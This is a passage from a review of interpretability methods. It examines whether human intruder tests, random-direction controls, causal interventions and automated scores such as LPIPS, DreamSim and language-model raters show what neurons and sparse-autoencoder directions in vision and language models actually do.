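One neuron responded to apples, sports fields and, in three photos, net-like patterns. The method returned one vector for apples and one for sports fields, but none for the nets. For another neuron, which responded to underwater scenes, the method returned either one concept or two, with scuba divers separate from coral, depending on the threshold. So the number of themes a neuron appears to mix depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

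Eight people, three of them experts, each answered four intruder questions about these vectors. All 32 answers were correct, and the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 89%. The researchers used the layer's first eight neurons to avoid choosing flattering examples. But nobody did the task with the neurons' own top photos, so we can't tell from the perfect score whether the vectors were more coherent than the neurons. An idealised neuron with two themes would score 75%, and a direct comparison could have shown whether real neurons score that low.

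O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the photos' activations have a much higher cosine similarity with the concept vector than with the neuron's own direction. This is nearly inevitable, because the average of many photos' activations will be closer to each photo's activations than a single neuron's direction is, even if the photos have no visible theme. For example, a photo that activates 100 neurons equally has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with any one neuron's direction, but 1 with the direction that weights all 100 equally.

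In an earlier experiment, *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of decomposing a network's last layer, one class at a time: non-negative matrix factorization, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds perpendicular directions, as singular value decomposition does, and its coefficients can be negative. Participants saw a photo with one concept highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class it matched, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also described each candidate in one or two words, and the researchers looked at how consistent the descriptions were. There were five practice images, then 15 test images.

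People best understood the concepts produced by non-negative factorization. PCA best preserved the network's predictions when Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction, with non-negative factorization close behind and clustering worst. As with the topic models of Chang and colleagues, the closest mathematical fit wasn't the easiest to understand. PCA's concepts may be harder to understand because a PCA direction can subtract a pattern as well as add one, so a photo can score highly because of what it lacks. Methods for learning directions give quite different results, so an advantage over neurons for one of them can't be assumed for the rest.

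The general belief that directions are easier to understand than neurons comes largely from studies of text. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues compared 162 neurons and directions from a small language model. According to Colin and colleagues, one of the researchers scored all of them, using passages from the whole range of activation strengths, and found the directions far more interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which Cammarata says means the rater could not form any hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, 100 random directions were on average significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons. The gap in the 2023 study is unlikely to be due entirely to one rater's taste, but scores from a single rater who helped develop the method are weak evidence of its size.

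### Would random directions do as well?

None of these human experiments included random directions, although the idea of testing them is older than most of the methods. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) compared the top images of single neurons with those of random directions, and the images seemed equally related in both cases. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, the top images for one random direction were digits with a similar rounded stroke. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual neurons.

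That conclusion came from looking at rows of images, without blinded observers or a score. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) later cited contrary evidence that neurons match labelled concepts more closely than random directions do. But labels can miss patterns that people see easily, so neither result settles how coherent random directions look to people.

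A trained network gives similar images similar activations, so a photo at the extreme end of any direction, even a random one, is likely to have similar photos beside it. People might therefore do well on a learned direction's group even if the method found nothing special.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held some parts of autoencoders at or near random values while training them on language model activations. A language model described each unit from the passages that activated it most. Another then used the description to predict which of 100 passages, half of which did activate the unit, would do so. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 on average, and a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.87.

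This looks damaging for autoencoders, but the closest competitor wasn't very random. Its encoder, which determines what activates each unit, was free to learn. Even the decoder had some freedom, since its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points. Such a direction can be written as

0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction),

where the two parts are perpendicular. The layer had 2,304 dimensions, so the random part would typically have a similarity of about 1/√2,304 ≈ 0.02 with any given pattern. After multiplication by 0.8, it contributes less than 0.02, while the learned part can contribute up to 0.6.

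For groups of images, the random-encoder baseline is more relevant, because the weights that decide what activates each unit are fixed before training. Only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Random units in a language model are therefore sometimes easy to describe, but learned ones score much better. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on autoencoders. Their experiments on synthetic data with known patterns give another reason for caution, because three of four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the data fairly well (71% of the variance) but recovered only 7–9% of the patterns.

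The simplest control would be to rank photos along directions with random weights and show the resulting groups to a third set of participants. The weights should be both positive and negative. If they are all positive, the rankings tend to follow each photo's total activation, and many directions will return the same photos.

A stricter control would also copy the selection procedure. The experimenter would take a neuron's top 300 photos, draw ten random directions in place of the fitted ones, and keep the one that is most often the strongest. If people scored 80% on these directions with matched panels, 3.8 of the 8.9 points between neurons and learned directions would come from combining neurons and choosing among ten candidates, and the other 5.1 from the factorization. If people scored 85%, the experiment would give no evidence that the factorization helped. If they did much worse on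 the random directions than on neurons, the result would contradict Szegedy and colleagues and suggest that individual neurons are a natural place to look for coherent image groups.

### Neurons that are cleaner than expected

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata trained versions of his repaired InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found nearly all of them easy to interpret. In the smaller networks a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, the small networks should have combined cars with unrelated things. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% or so have two related ones.

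Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how far down the activations one looks. They also rest on the judgement of researchers and their tools, much like the score of 0 out of 14 that pointed the other way. Without disinterested observers, it's hard to know how much of the change comes from better networks and how much from more generous judgements. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

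Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have a single role or one that far outweighs the others. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a language model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that were also true of vision networks, it would matter less that Zimmermann and colleagues found people do badly with queries from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

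*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing neurons with transcoders, which learn to imitate a layer using sparse directions. Neurons respond to several unrelated things over a broad range of activations, but their top activations can be as consistent as those of the learned units. The image experiments partly test this, because Colin and colleagues took their reference images from the top 0.3% of photos, and neurons were still 4 to 9 points behind the learned directions. Either vision networks differ from language models in this respect, or choosing the most common direction produced the gap.

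A neuron can also have one role even though its inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that makes a language model more likely to produce the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. A reader who saw only the passages would call the neuron polysemantic. The image experiments can't detect such a role because participants see what activates a unit but not what the unit does, so a low score for a neuron doesn't prove that the network uses it for several unrelated purposes.

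The neuron for cats and cars is a good candidate for a new test. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues had found no property common to its images, but according to the news report, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. An experimenter could show people the neuron's top photos and then have them choose between two new ones, one with a V shape, such as an open shirt collar, and one without. The experimenter would first check that the neuron responds more strongly to the photo with the V shape. People who had learned only "cats and cars" would have to guess. A second group could read the words "V shape" instead of seeing the top photos. If the second group chose correctly and the first didn't, the neuron would have a single theme that people can use once told about it, but don't find in its top images.

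## What a coherent group does not show about the model

Suppose people learn "V shape" from a neuron's top images and pass every test on it. They have recognised what those images share, but they don't know whether the neuron responds to V shapes in other kinds of photo, whether the V is what activates it, or whether the network uses the neuron to recognise anything. The claim that the neuron detects V shapes is about the model, and it can be false even if the group of images is perfectly coherent.

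### A pattern that changes with the collection

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on where its top examples come from. They studied the last layer of BERT, an early general-purpose language model, with sentences from four collections: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and novels. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset described dated historical events, and those from the novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw the top sentences from only one collection would have had a clear but much too narrow idea of what activates the neuron.

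Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences to find out how common this was. They didn't know whether a set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
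| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences clearly share something, but in BERT, random directions did as well as neurons. The human experiments on learned image directions lacked this comparison. People also see patterns easily, since individual annotators reported a pattern in 19 of their 58 judgements of random sentences (last row). Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

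Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the activations. As with images, the most extreme examples in any direction are often neighbours that resemble each other. The four collections lie in largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, so each supplies different neighbours. Within a single collection, 23–30% of the word-neuron pairs the researchers examined showed a trend, with the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections.

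A unit in a vision network may follow a pattern in one dataset that doesn't hold in others. Most of the image experiments couldn't have detected this because they take both the reference images and the queries from ImageNet, so a high score shows only that the pattern carries over to more ImageNet photos. An experimenter could test for it by keeping the reference images and drawing the queries from street scenes or wildlife cameras. If accuracy fell to chance, the pattern might still be real within ImageNet, but it would be a poor description of the unit in general.

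### Displays that hide what a unit does

Synthetic images are easier to corrupt. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that a unit that responds to feathers in photos produces synthetic images of something else, such as a donut. They added a classifier whose output *E* is 1 for photos and 0 for synthetic images, including the noise from which these start. If *F* is the activation of the feather unit, *D* that of a donut unit and *k* a very large number, the new unit in essence computes

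A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

The first term is zero for a photo, so A = F, and the second term is zero for a synthetic image, so A = D. A program that generates an image to raise A therefore draws a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues applied this change to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made the synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

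If someone manipulated a feather unit's synthetic images to show donuts, nine of those images would still form a coherent group, and people would find any intruder among them. A task with photos as queries would expose the manipulation, because people looking for donuts couldn't tell which photo activates the unit. The photos that most activate a unit offer some protection but no guarantee, and Geirhos and colleagues cite later work in which researchers manipulated those too.

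Almost no real network contains such a circuit, so the researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. In every layer, they compared the activations caused by each class's synthetic image with those caused by photos of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, these activations were about as dissimilar as those caused by photos of unrelated classes. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have unusual edges and colours. But the difference persisted in layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where a faithful picture of a cat should cause activations similar to those caused by cat photos.

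Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a unit's extremes guarantee very little about the rest of its behaviour. Suppose that activations run from 0 to 1, and someone knows which image gives 0 and which gives 1. Guessing 0.5 for every other image gives an error of at most 0.5. According to the theorem, no other method that uses only those two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could have the same two extremes and very different activations in between. The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Still, the steep fall in accuracy that Zimmermann and colleagues measured with less extreme photos suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

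### Predicting the effect of a change

When the two queries are different photos, people who mistake a feather unit for a bird unit usually still choose correctly. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by making both queries from the same photo.

In one experiment, participants saw two copies of a photo that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1, each partly covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide. The square was placed to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants also saw nine reference images and chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more. If the photo showed a bird, they would have to decide whether hiding the wing matters more than hiding the beak, and knowing that the reference images all show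 birds would not help them decide.

The experiment covered 18 units, with 50 online workers in each of five conditions. Workers were right 60% of the time (±3 points) without any reference images, 67% (±4) with synthetic images, and 66–67% in the three conditions that included photos. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the workers. Simple rules that ignore the unit also came close. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives about 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch of the photo.

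By comparison, participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments on the same network were right 92% of the time when they chose between two different photos. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a square of fixed size may miss the part that matters, and some pairs of copies differed little in activation. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. Finding the right spot in the reference photos doesn't seem to be the only difficulty, because people did no better when the researchers blurred everything except the most important patch of each photo.

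In a vision transformer, a unit may be active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the photo, since these networks pass information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, therefore looked for the patches that cause the activation rather than those where it is strongest. One direction in CLIP seemed to respond to open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, as in a roaring face. When they tested this by inserting patches, the patches their method chose controlled the activation better than the most active ones. This problem affects the clicking experiments on vision transformers less than it might seem, because RISE bases its heatmaps on hiding parts of the photo.

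### Whether the groups help people predict the model

The usual reason for showing people a network's concepts is to help them anticipate what it will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, built a benchmark around that aim and tested it with 1,150 online participants. A participant studies five images along with the model's prediction for each and an explanation, then predicts the model's answers for seven new images without any explanation. This happens three times. The utility of an explanation is

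average accuracy after training with it / average accuracy after training without it.

A score of 1 means that the explanation made no difference. An answer counts as right if it matches the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

The benchmark has three scenarios. In the first, a model distinguishes huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model sorts leaves from two plant families that untrained people can't easily tell apart. In the third, a network confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and people have to work out when this happens. The first and third scenarios have equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so people who only name the animal do badly.

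The original study tested only heatmaps that mark the important parts of an image. Fel and colleagues later ran the benchmark on CRAFT, which adds groups of image crops for each concept.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanation | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy with CRAFT | 94% | 86% | 52% |
| Utility of CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT's groups without its heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
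| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT removed 86% of the errors that people otherwise made for huskies and wolves, and 44% for leaves. This is good evidence that people can learn something true about a model from concepts. The contribution of the groups themselves is less clear, because without CRAFT's own heatmaps they were barely better than the best ordinary heatmaps for huskies and wolves, and equal to them for leaves.

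With the foxes, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations predicted the model worse than people who had seen none. The explanations clearly didn't help, but the shortfall may be partly due to chance or distraction, since heatmaps that didn't depend on the model also scored below 1 here, at 0.94.

Colin and colleagues proposed in 2021 that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. Both species have ears and snouts, and a bright spot on an ear doesn't show which ear shape matters. CRAFT was meant to identify those features, but it failed too. People may easily recognise a crop of fox ears as ears but miss the subtle difference that affects the network's output. Coherence would then be high and utility low. However, Fel and colleagues ran their intruder test as a separate experiment, so one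 can't match the coherence and utility scores group by group, and the fox concepts may instead have been incoherent.

Predicting a model's answers is a different task from making good decisions with its help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people made the fat judgment themselves, most with the AI's advice. Some explanations showed four photos of meals that the AI classed as similar, and others listed ingredients.

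People asked to predict the AI's answers were right 64% of the time whether the explanations were photos or lists, and 62% preferred the photos. Among people who made real decisions with the AI's advice, 63% preferred the lists. But when that advice was wrong, those who saw photos got 63% of the answers right, compared with 48% for those who saw lists. So the prediction task missed this difference, and most people in the real task preferred the explanations that helped them less when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it and trust the AI.

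This was only one task, though both experiments gave the same main results when the researchers repeated them. An intruder test is even further from a real decision because it doesn't include the model's answer. The participants' mistaken preferences also resemble people's misplaced confidence about DINOv2's units.

### Units that matter but look incoherent

So far, people have understood less than a coherent group suggested. The model can also depend on a unit that people don't understand, and a researcher who shows only the coherent groups will leave that unit out.

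Suppose five units account for 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of a model's decision, and people's intruder scores for them are 45%, 90%, 85%, 95% and 88%. A researcher who keeps only the units that score above 80% can present four concepts that are clear and real, but will omit the most important unit, which accounts for 40% of the decision. Reporting the share of importance that the selected units cover would at least make the omission visible.

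Colin and colleagues chose the units for their 2026 study by importance, so the low scores for DINOv2 and SigLIP concern units that matter for classification. They suggest that such networks may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but are hard for people to understand. The scores fit this explanation, but a display that fails to show what a unit responds to, such as the layout of a whole scene, would also produce low scores. The study also excluded the most widely active units, roughly 7 to 90 candidates per network, so the published scores don't cover them even if some of them matter to the model.

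Older experiments studied selectivity, which is how much a unit prefers one class to the others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for the task. A review, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), describes mixed results since then. Experiments that removed several units at once suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial, and in language models, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others. The review also warns against relying on the removal of single units. Other units in the network may well do the same job. Selectivity is different from coherence, because a unit that responds to grass can be perfectly coherent and still respond to images from dozens of classes.

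*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) measures how well neurons match labelled concepts. An image classifier tended to be more accurate on images that activated its better-matched neurons, but the correlation was only 0.31. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another tended to be less accurate when its better-matched neurons were active. Neither result supports the assumption that the units people understand are the ones responsible for a model's good performance.

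### Is coherence at least necessary?

Defenders of human tests can reply that coherence was only meant as a necessary condition. Geirhos and colleagues treat their own check on synthetic images this way, counting failure as evidence against a method but not counting success as proof that the method is sound. On this view, a group with a high intruder score still needs further testing.

Whether a group needs to be coherent depends on the purpose. It does if people are to learn what a unit responds to from its top images alone. But a unit can matter to the network without a coherent group, since training rewards accuracy and not the use of patterns that people recognise. People can also sometimes understand a unit by other means. They learned some groups better from a phrase than from examples, and Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron makes sense only to someone who looks at its effect on the output.

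The reply can also be tested. If coherence is necessary for usefulness, explanations made of incoherent groups should never help people predict a model. An experimenter could measure the coherence of every CRAFT group for the huskies and wolves, then train some people with only the most coherent groups and others with only the least coherent, choosing groups of similar importance. If people trained with the least coherent groups still predicted the model better than people without explanations, a low coherence score would not be a good enough reason to discard a group.

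A low score justifies concluding that this display doesn't work for these people. Researchers who use it to judge the unit itself will miss the patterns that are hardest to notice in any other way.

### Importance scores and interventions

To learn whether the model uses a group's concept, researchers have to examine the model. Importance scores based on rates of change, such as those of Colin and colleagues, are cheap, but they describe only very small changes, and Fel and colleagues consider them noisy in large networks. CRAFT instead multiplies each concept's coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, called masks, and records how much the class score *Y* varies. The importance of concept *i*, its total Sobol index, is

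Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variation that remains when every mask except concept *i*'s is fixed. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept has an index of 90% and the second 10%. If Y = M₁ × M₂, each has an index of 57%. The two indices then add up to more than 100% because each concept's effect depends on the other.

Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts in order of importance. The class score fell faster than with a ranking based on rates of change. But they removed the concepts from CRAFT's reconstruction of the activations, so anything the factorization fails to capture gets no importance.

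An intervention on one unit should also be specific, changing the matching feature much more than the others. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests for this in a toy model whose true features are known. The test presents one feature alone, sets the matching unit to zero, and divides the drop in that feature's output by the average change in all the others. If the feature drops by 0.8 and the others change by 0.05, the ratio is 16. A ratio near 1 means that removing the unit affected that feature about as much as the others. A learned direction can match a true feature exactly and still have no effect, because the autoencoder may fail to activate it when the feature is present.

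Vision researchers increasingly ask for both kinds of evidence. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation to be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments, and usable for making precise changes to the model's behaviour. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that coherent top images may not show that a feature has any influence on what the model does.

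The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues partly combines the two, but its importance scores measure how much a unit matters to a simple ImageNet classifier that the researchers trained on top of each network. A unit that matters little to that classifier could matter a lot when someone uses DINOv2 to segment medical scans.

A fuller test would check the participants' descriptions against the model. Suppose people say a unit responds to fish scales. The experimenter could smooth the scales in some photos and blur an equally large patch of background in others, then check that only the first change lowers the unit's activation. A second check would be to set the unit to zero, which should lower the score for fish more than the scores for other classes. If the first check succeeds and the second fails, people have understood the unit correctly, but the model doesn't need it to recognise fish.

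Measures taken on the model can't replace the human test. In the 2021 benchmark, Colin and colleagues also scored each heatmap method by how much the model's output fell when they removed the pixels the method marked as important. Methods that scored well were no more useful to people than the others, and perhaps slightly less useful.

Interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that changing a chosen part of a model's activations can create an illusion of understanding. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even good explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the practical examples result from how they trained and evaluated their interventions. Whoever is right, an intervention needs its own control, such as an equally large change along a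 random direction. If that change lowers the score for fish just as much, the experiment shows only that the network is easy to disturb.

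## Automatic measures in place of human observers

GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014, has roughly 7,000 units. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of them in the two-choice task would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. A sparse autoencoder can add tens of thousands of directions to test in a single layer. Several groups have therefore written programs meant to predict how people would do on the task.

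Researchers can check such a program by computing its scores for units that people have already been tested on and measuring how well those scores correlate with human accuracy. The 2023 study published its participants' answers about 767 units for this purpose. Even a perfect measure would not reach a correlation of 1, because human scores based on 30 answers per unit are noisy. The highest correlation possible with this noise is called the noise ceiling.

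### Similar images as a sign of coherence

The images in a coherent group should look alike. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) measures this with an index, the average similarity between all pairs of the five images that activate a unit most strongly. One of the paper's similarity measures, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images produce in a separate trained network.

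To check LPIPS against people, researchers had a program do the two-choice task. The program used LPIPS to compare each query with the nine strongly activating images and chose the query with the closest match. Its choices agreed best with people's in the early layers of ResNet-50, where the AUC reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was worse in later layers.

This check covers the similarity measure but not the index built on it. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index because the program's accuracy was often at its maximum, so it could not distinguish good units from very good ones. They then used the index to compare neurons with directions found by k-means in a network trained on small photos, and the directions scored higher. But no one had tested people on those directions. K-means groups images with similar activations, so one would expect its directions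 to score higher on similarity whether or not people find the groups easier to learn.

### A program that takes the two-choice test

In 2024 Zimmermann and colleagues developed the simulated task into a score of its own. Their program adds up the evidence *e* for the correct answer from both panels, using the formula given earlier, and its probability of choosing correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−e / 0.16)).

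The published formula multiplies *e* by 0.16, but 0.16 must be a divisor. Because *e* is built from cosine similarities and cannot exceed 4, multiplying would limit scores to about 0.65, while the reported scores reach 0.99.

Suppose the correct query has a similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating panel and 0.30 to the weakly activating panel, while the wrong query has similarities of 0.30 and 0.40. Then e = 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and p = 0.87. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. The similarities come from DreamSim, a program trained partly on people's judgements of which images look alike.

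Across the 767 units, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80, close to the estimated noise ceiling of 0.82. Replacing DreamSim with LPIPS lowered the correlation to about 0.5, and replacing it with DISTS, another older measure, lowered it to 0.70. All three reached 0.98 or 0.99 on averages for whole networks, so a measure that is mediocre for single units can look almost perfect on averages. The 14 averages also include two networks tested in several settings, presumably the harder versions of the task, where people did much worse. The program could therefore achieve a high correlation just by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if it could not rank the nine networks, which people found about equally easy.

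A better test is to predict human scores before collecting them. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the automatic score for untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network, and tested 236 people on them. People did much better on the high-scoring units, and the correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.85. Leaving out the middle of the range makes a high correlation easier to get, but the predictions clearly hold for new units.

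What the program predicts, however, is accuracy in this particular task, including correct answers that people reach by elimination or by kind of object.

This matters for the later survey of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5), but the human study of nine networks had found no such link. The trend may be real, or elimination may work less well in the more accurate networks. Running the control for elimination on people, with a few networks from each end of the ranking, would help determine which explanation is right.

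### Weighting every photo by its activation

The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues uses all the photos in a collection, not only the top ones. It first rescales a unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With *a*ₙ for the rescaled activation on photo *n*, and *s*ₙₘ for the similarity of photos *n* and *m* according to a separate network such as DINOv2, the score is

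MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, summed over all pairs of different photos.

This is the weighted average that they describe in words. Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which gives very different values. In an invented collection of 1,000 photos, ten koala photos activate a unit fully. Any two koala photos have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have 0.01.

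| Activation on the other 990 photos | Weighted average | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00008 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Pach and colleagues report a score of 0.9 for a real unit that responds to koalas, so they must have used the weighted average.

The second row shows a more serious problem. The unit's top ten photos are the same koalas as before, and people would learn the group just as easily, but the score drops sharply because the other 990 photos outweigh them. Ordinary neurons have the same problem because they are active to some degree in most photos. In the last layer of CLIP, neurons had an average score of 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002, while the directions of sparse autoencoders averaged up to 0.23. People have found large differences between the neurons of a single network, and a score that is practically the same for every neuron cannot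 reflect them. Much of the gap between neurons and directions may come from how many photos activate a unit rather than how coherent its top photos are.

In the human study behind this score, the majority choice matched the score for 79% of pairs. Agreement rose from 56% for pairs whose scores were less than 0.1 apart to at least 93% for those more than 0.8 apart, and the study used about the same number of pairs at each size of difference. Two units picked at random will usually be closer in score than the pairs in the study, so the score would predict people's choice between them less than 79% of the time. Because the question people answered was partly about similarity, the study supports the score mainly as a measure of perceived similarity.

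### Language models as observers

Researchers can give a language model the same task as human observers. Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder task for text to Claude Sonnet 3.5, and its accuracy on 56 units correlated with their own at 0.84. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder 27% of the time, barely above chance, and its correlation was 0.64. They also tried a method that needs less computation, which turns each passage into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Its correlation was 0.48, perhaps because it takes little account of which word activated the unit.

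The four larger language models' scores agreed more with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human scores (0.77 to 0.84). Noise explains part of this, since the models answered 100 questions per unit and the researchers answered 10 to 20. The models may also share tendencies that people don't have. People mostly did better than Claude, so a unit on which Claude fails may still be clear to people.

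*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same task to a model of protein structure. A language model receives five stretches of protein and looks for the one that lacks the common pattern. It first checks for the simplest pattern, a shared amino acid. Few lay people could do this task, so biochemists would have to check the language model's answers.

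The comparisons for images are more limited. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated synthetic images made by three methods for 100 units, without knowing which method had made each image. The people and both models gave the same method the highest ratings. But a rater choosing at random would pick that method a third of the time, and agreeing on the best method does not show that the models can tell a coherent unit from an incoherent one.

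### How much can fourteen images show?

Chiaburu and colleagues used captions to build a score for vision models that works through written explanations. Their program cuts each photo into 16 squares and uses a captioning model to describe every square. A language model takes the captions for five of a unit's top photos, along with the unit's activations, and generates a possible explanation of what the unit responds to. It then uses this explanation to predict the activations in ten other photos, five from the top and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry information.

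They compared the program with the 16 participants in their survey about "branches" and "water", who saw the actual photos. Across 14 images, the program's success correlated with the participants' at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The true correlation could be close to zero, or higher than that of the simulated two-choice task. The table compares this result with those of the other studies. The intervals in its first three rows are approximate and based on the number of units.

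| Automatic measure | Compared on | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-choice task (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 767 units | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Claude as intruder finder (Paulo and Belrose) | 56 text units | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Lists of numbers for passages (Paulo and Belrose) | 56 text units | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.66 |
| Captions and a language model (Chiaburu and colleagues) | 14 images | 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.87 |

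Narrowing the last interval to about 0.1 on either side would take about 150 independent images. The main problem, however, is that all 14 images come from the same two units, and more images from those units would not solve it. Researchers want such a score to rank units, and two units allow only one comparison. Both the program and the people did better on "water" than on "branches", but their rankings would agree half the time by chance.

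The program also did better than the people on both units, scoring 0.88 against 0.63 for water and 0.66 against 0.51 for branches. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) likewise reports that its automatic measures of clarity, similarity and polysemanticity often outperformed participants, and suggests that they can be more reliable than people. Outperforming people is useful for finding out what a unit responds to. But a measure of coherence should fail where people do, or it will give high scores to patterns that nobody can see.

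### Measures that disagree with each other

Chiaburu and colleagues also computed seven measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and photo collection. Most pairs of measures correlated moderately at best. The caption score and the monosemanticity score, the two that measure more than the autoencoder's own structure, showed no clear relation. DINOv2's own neurons scored better than the autoencoder's directions on monosemanticity (0.060 against 0.050) but worse on the caption score (0.28 against 0.35).

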